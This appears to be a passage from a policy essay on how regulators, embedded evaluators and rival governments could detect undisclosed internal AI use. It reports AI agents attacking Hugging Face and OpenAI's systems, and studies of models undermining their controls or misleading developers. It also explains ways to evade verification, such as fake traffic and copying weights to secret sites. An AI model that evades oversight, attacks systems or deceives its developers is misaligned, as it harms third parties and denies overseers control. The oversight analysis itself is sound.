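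Usage is the least well covered category, although it is the most important one for self-improvement. The Beijing scientists' red line depends on whether people still approve and assist the work, so a regulator would need to know what share of experiments agents chose for themselves, who reviewed the results and how often a person overruled the agents. These are also among the facts competitors would most like to know. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators, which makes particular sense here because a regulator could check human involvement without publishing the company's research methods.

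### Employees who know the report is wrong

If a developer leaves a model out of its reports, an employee may be the only person able to tell officials. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous warnings and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation into the warning.

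These protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover. If an employee shows that a warning probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can also order temporary relief while the case continues.

But the special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who watches agents take over the design of the next model may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but letting AI do the research isn't a violation. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, as Mills' sources did.

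The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, though New York's general labour law protects some reports of illegal or dangerous conduct. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, goes further. It can protect people who go public after officials fail to act, or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, but it is much less likely to help a researcher in San Francisco.

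Anthropic has its own rules for employees who suspect a breach of its safety policy. Anthropic (2026) says a March update expanded the ways to report and let staff ask informally about possible violations. Under the policy, the company also promises protection from retaliation and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. These promises could cover employees whom SB 53 does not, but Anthropic investigates the complaints itself.

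### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive has argued for stricter rules than these. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal framework, arguing that faster progress had made transparency alone "no longer sufficient". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The framework would also let the government block risky models and fine companies for false statements.

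Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to stop risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Deutscher (2026) covered the proposals on 30 November in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

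The wait would be new because it would apply to internal use. Existing public reporting duties mostly begin at release, after staff may have used a model for months. Under Amodei's plan, a developer would have to establish that a new model was much stronger before using it for AI research, and officials or evaluators would have two or three months to examine it. That is early enough to prevent some breaches of the red line on self-improvement, rather than only record them.

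The wait would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to define "much stronger", and whether a model qualified could depend heavily on the test. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was large on Anthropic's own research problems but slight on a general index. A company could also make many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait. Outsiders can't see when a model starts helping with research, so a company could start using one early unless someone inside was checking.

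David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Some of the evidence fits that description. Anthropic already publishes risk reports at least every six months, and California already requires incident reports within 15 days, so a federal law like the June proposal would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

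The objection is weaker against the waiting period, because a delay before using a much stronger model hurts the company that has one most. If rivals' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90, enough to erase a modest lead. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose this rule unless it expected to be behind or thought it could influence the definition of "much stronger". Sacks' charge is also about motive, and a proposal can be good even if it is self-interested.

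Anthropic is delaying the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The delay may make the public safer, but it doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model, and it lengthens the period in which reporting rules for internal use matter most.

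### When the developer writes the report

A duty to report removes some of a company's reasons for staying silent. The company doesn't need to gain publicity from a confidential report, and its rivals can't read it. If the company has nothing to hide, the report takes little more than staff time, so even a small threat of punishment should make it comply. The laws will probably work well for ordinary information about risk.

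These laws give developers much less reason to confess to a breach. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company they cover, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Suppose that internal use of a model is worth $1 billion to its developer, and that an honest report would add a 1% chance that the government orders it to stop. The expected loss from reporting is $10 million, ten times California's maximum fine, and a developer that leaves out the breach may never be caught. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a more serious threat to a large company if the rules apply.

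Developers have reasons besides fines to report truthfully. A false report usually needs the cooperation of several people, any of whom might later talk, and companies care about their reputations. State law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which makes some of its promises legally binding. But Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its promise to analyse certain internal models within 30 days may not be legally enforceable.

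Companies sometimes report embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. For 11 months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. Most coverage of the report led with the misalignment rating. Anthropic probably disclosed the failure partly because it was obliged to write regularly about safety, since a company would have little reason to mention such a failure when announcing a new model.

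A developer's report on its own models is least reliable where the judgement is hardest. The company chooses the tests, decides which models are significantly more dangerous and interprets ambiguous results. Even an honest company can get these wrong, especially if a model has misled it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the risk reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. California and New York don't require developers to include the underlying test data in their summaries, so officials there may not be able to tell a sound assessment from a poor one.

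Kwon and Casper suggest asking for the underlying data and methods, and making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent an internal system. They also suggest barring a company from releasing new products until it can show that its internal use complies with the rules. That could cost a company far more than $1 million, and the company would have to report honestly on its secret models to earn money from public ones. But they point out that a penalty for hiding a model works only if someone can find out that the company hid it.

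## Can outside evaluators and other governments see what is not announced?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators study unreleased models from inside the companies. These evaluators can find things that no test of a public product would show. But the companies control much of what the evaluators see, and can remove sensitive evidence from what the evaluators publish. Foreign governments normally get only the published version, so a red line agreed between countries would need other checks. Most checks researchers have proposed are better at finding large training runs than at finding out what a company's staff do with a finished model.

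### Inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the company has started with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do.

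METR can publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides which facts fall into them. Anthropic says it can't publish all the safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the unpublished evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

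METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of these terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic's redactions covered most of the key evidence, and METR struggled to describe some of the redactions without revealing what had been redacted.

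Later that month Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Britain is a friendly country whose AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic, but its legislators still have to rely on METR's own account for much of what it found.

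Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners have much more power, because they work for the government and a bank can't send them home or edit their reports. No American law obliges Anthropic to host METR, so Anthropic could end the arrangement. However, METR can tell the public more than bank examiners can, because governments usually keep examiners' reports confidential. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

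### Inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the task, OpenAI lets them examine unreleased models, checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records. Researchers who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its devices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication.

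The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it studies | Who decides what it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic, which grants access similar to that of its own risk staff | Its findings, after Anthropic's redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI and METR agree on the run and the access; METR sets priorities within them | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
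| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine the measures meant to control them | OpenAI, within four agreed questions | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and other misbehaviour | OpenAI, which can refuse requests for more | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Signals inside models during training | OpenAI, according to the task | Some lessons, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

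Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI deception, has the task most relevant to internal deployment. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The questions they will investigate include whether models have tried to undermine their controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, whether training encourages such behaviour, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

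OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a stricter rule for conversations with employees, under which Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

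The rules also make it harder for an employee to give a warning. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to tell the team about a hidden model would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

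*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, that gives Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning. At least one of these models is for internal use only, and under the agreement Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that one had crossed a red line, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public.

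Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. OpenAI can limit these projects without cancelling them by declining to extend them when they finish.

Some safety researchers think OpenAI has gone back on Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She wanted evaluators to interview staff because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators could ask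 to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

Mowshowitz agrees that the arrangements fall short of the promise but welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to let in credible investigators. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on what OpenAI says about them.

### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

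The attack on Hugging Face had earlier led to outsiders working inside OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days on site between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI originally invited them for two days. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put together the data, it invited them back for two more. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, so they returned again to examine a fuller set of transcripts.

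The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a name that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually one agent's name for itself. If the investigators had left after two days, they might well have published that mistake.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also left out how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix. On these subjects, the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication or try to confirm.

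OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR said that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

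The investigators also had more evidence than they could read closely, with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about eight minutes per transcript, even if they did nothing else. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data.

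METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften its wording, even if it never changes a finding.

Even with these limits, the investigation made public much about the agents' behaviour that OpenAI could otherwise have kept private. But it began after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, so the investigators knew what to look for. Evaluators searching for an undisclosed breach would have no known victim or date to start from.

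### Can the evaluators be trusted?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Writing in September, after Amodei's promise but before METR's embedded team started, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thought accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

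The complaint about authority is hard to answer because Anthropic can still decide whether METR stays. The complaint about independence is weaker now that METR has published its awkward finding about Anthropic's threshold for automated research. An evaluator that just wanted to please Anthropic could have repeated the company's more reassuring public estimate. Still, one finding doesn't show what METR would do if its access were at risk.

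In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that companies' safety claims are usually too vague for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could spot weak investigations themselves. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

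She admits that time and trade secrets get in the way, and that even the Hugging Face report left out the investigators' prompts and code. That report still came fairly close to her standard. The redactions left METR's November assessment of Anthropic much further from it.

Even perfectly independent evaluators can vouch only for the models and training runs they know about, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single run. A company could address this by giving evaluators records of everything its chips are doing. If the declared projects accounted for only 80% of the chips in use, the evaluators could ask about the rest. They would still need to check that the declared projects were labeled accurately.

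### What a rival government would have to believe

An agreement on red lines between the United States and China would last only if each government believed the other's developers were complying. Current arrangements give them little reason to believe this. California requires developers to send confidential reports to state officials, but China has no right to read them. METR, an American nonprofit, depends on agreements with American companies for its access. Chinese officials have no particular reason to trust it, and American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese evaluator working at a Chinese company.

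A home government might also want to hide a breach. Suppose a company develops a model that can attack well-defended computer systems on its own, and its government wants to use it. The company could report the model honestly and promptly to its regulator, and the regulator could then keep it secret for military reasons. The rival government would learn nothing, even though the domestic reporting system had worked as intended.

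The United States and China took a small step towards sharing information in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version used "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same basic account from the Chinese side.

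The channel could be useful in an emergency. For example, if an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, American officials could explain that the attack was an accident and help to stop it. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which serve a similar purpose.

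But a government can use a hotline to share only what it knows and chooses to say. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so American officials could not have learned the cause from the company during that week. The wording the two governments published in September doesn't define an incident, so a model that crossed a red line inside a sealed data centre might not count as one. The wording also doesn't require either country to report incidents or give either the right to inspect anything.

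### Unreleased models in China

The public knows very little about unreleased models at Chinese developers. Many of these companies release strong models as files that anyone can download and test, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. Such a release shows what a developer had by that date, but not what other models it has kept unreleased. Neither METR's study of internal models nor the embedded evaluator programmes of October and November covered a Chinese company.

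The generative AI rules that China adopted in 2023 don't cover purely internal models. They require providers of certain public services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, but they exempt companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Purely internal models are similarly outside the parts of American state law that require public reports on particular models. Chinese officials may know more through informal contacts with the companies, but outsiders can't see that.

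An American negotiator couldn't safely assume that the gap between Chinese developers' internal and released models is small, or that it is large. It may be small because these developers have had trouble buying the best chips, which may leave them less computing power for models they don't sell, and because releasing models openly helps them win users abroad. It may be large because a Chinese company that automated part of its research would gain the same advantage from secrecy as an American one, and its government might encourage it to keep quiet.

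### Ways to catch a secret training run

Since 2024, researchers have worked out in some detail how countries could check compliance with an agreement on AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined ten methods for finding forbidden training runs and data centres. Some, such as studying satellite images, energy use and customs records, need no help from the suspected country. Others need its permission to send inspectors, or depend on special features in the chips.

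| Method | What it could detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and customs records | Large data centres and big shipments of chips | What the chips are doing |
| Records of training runs | A run above an agreed size, if the records are complete | What staff do with the finished model |
| Monitoring devices on chips or networks | Thousands of chips working together on one model | Why staff are running a finished model |
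| Inspections | Undeclared equipment, false records and some forbidden projects | Work at secret sites or between visits |
| Protected disclosure by staff | Hidden projects and how much people contribute to the research | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to report |

Inspectors can check training records without trusting the developer. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps its checkpoints and a record of the data. An inspector then picks a short stretch of the training run, repeats it from one checkpoint and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. A developer that had falsified the record would find it very hard to produce checkpoints that passed. The fingerprints would also help inspectors find runs that the developer hadn't declared.

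This works best for runs that need a great many chips, but more efficient methods make it less reliable to assume that a run will need that many, as Kaplan's figures for Claude showed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 2024, and its figures imply that this took about two months. A country with hundreds of thousands of chips could hide a run of that size much more easily than a run that needed a whole data centre. Inspectors could lower the size threshold, but they would then have to check far more ordinary projects.

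### Why internal use is harder to spot

A large training run produces a recognisable pattern of traffic between chips. Thousands of chips update the same model, so they constantly exchange results, often for weeks. A monitoring device could detect this pattern without reading any of the developer's data.

Using a finished model looks different from training one. Each copy needs relatively few chips and can work without exchanging data with the other copies. The work is much the same, and the chips run similar software, whether the model is answering customers' questions or the company's own agents are writing code or designing experiments. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use, because much of the work consists of running the model to generate attempts, which the developer then grades.

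The agents that wrote the Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic, for example, produced only about 460 million tokens a day. If a company produces a trillion tokens a day for its customers, a project of that size adds less than 0.05%, which is too little for anyone watching a power meter to notice.

Automating a whole company's research would take far more computing power, so it should be easier to detect. The audits of computing power that Larsen and Dean propose would help detect it. Inspectors might also compare how much text the models generate with how much leaves the data centre, because answers to customers have to leave it, while text generated for research can stay inside.

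However, a company could defeat that comparison by sending meaningless data to imaginary customers, which would take little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, a trillion tokens come to four terabytes. Spread over a day, this is about 370 megabits per second, which a fast office internet connection can carry. If the traffic were encrypted to protect real customers' privacy, inspectors couldn't easily tell the fake data from the real data.

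Even with a complete record of which model ran on which chip, inspectors couldn't be sure whether a company had crossed the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement, because an experiment designed by an AI agent may use the same code and chips as one designed by a person. Inspectors would also need to see the company's research records, and to interview staff to find out whether human approval was more than a formality.

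Red lines on abilities need a different kind of check. To decide whether an internal model can carry out a serious cyberattack alone, inspectors would have to run the model or trust someone who had. A chip monitor might help them discover that the model exists, but not how good it is at hacking.

### Could countries build checks they trust?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues are cautiously optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identify six largely independent approaches countries could eventually use to check large-scale AI development and deployment. These include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

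Using several methods could make up for the weaknesses of each. If each of six methods had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. The true figure would be higher because real failures would often be connected. For example, a secret data centre full of smuggled chips would evade every method that relies on monitoring declared chips.

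Supporters of verification also argue that inspectors needn't see everything. A developer could hand over a digital fingerprint of its records, which reveals nothing by itself but makes later changes detectable. It would open the records only if inspectors challenged it, perhaps on a secure computer that reported only whether the rules had been followed. Similarly, under the New START nuclear arms treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

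Automated research is harder to protect in this way. A warhead count reveals little about how to build a warhead, but a rival could use records of how agents design experiments to speed up its own research. Anthropic wouldn't give British legislators the full evidence behind METR's assessment, so it is unlikely to want to show similar records to Chinese inspectors. Governments worried about espionage would probably object too.

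The same worries stopped an inspection system in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI inspectors would have some advantages over biological weapons inspectors, because advanced chips come from few factories and large data centres use a lot of power. But those advantages shrink once a model is finished. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a country could train it at a declared site and carry a copy to a secret one on a portable drive.

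The secret site could then run a few copies on a modest number of chips, which might be enough for a cyberattack. To speed up a whole research programme, the country would probably need to hide thousands of chips and the electricity they use. Verification therefore seems more likely to catch large-scale automated research than a small team using one dangerous model. It would also deter some violations by making them more expensive.

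Staff might report projects that technical monitoring misses. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then hid a huge weapons programme partly inside a network of nominally civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected the programme existed, but they learned much more about its scale after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, when it had been running for about 15 years. An AI researcher who saw a forbidden project could report it much sooner if an agreement gave them a safe way to contact inspectors. But both governments in the agreement would have to let their citizens report secrets to a body that included their rival.
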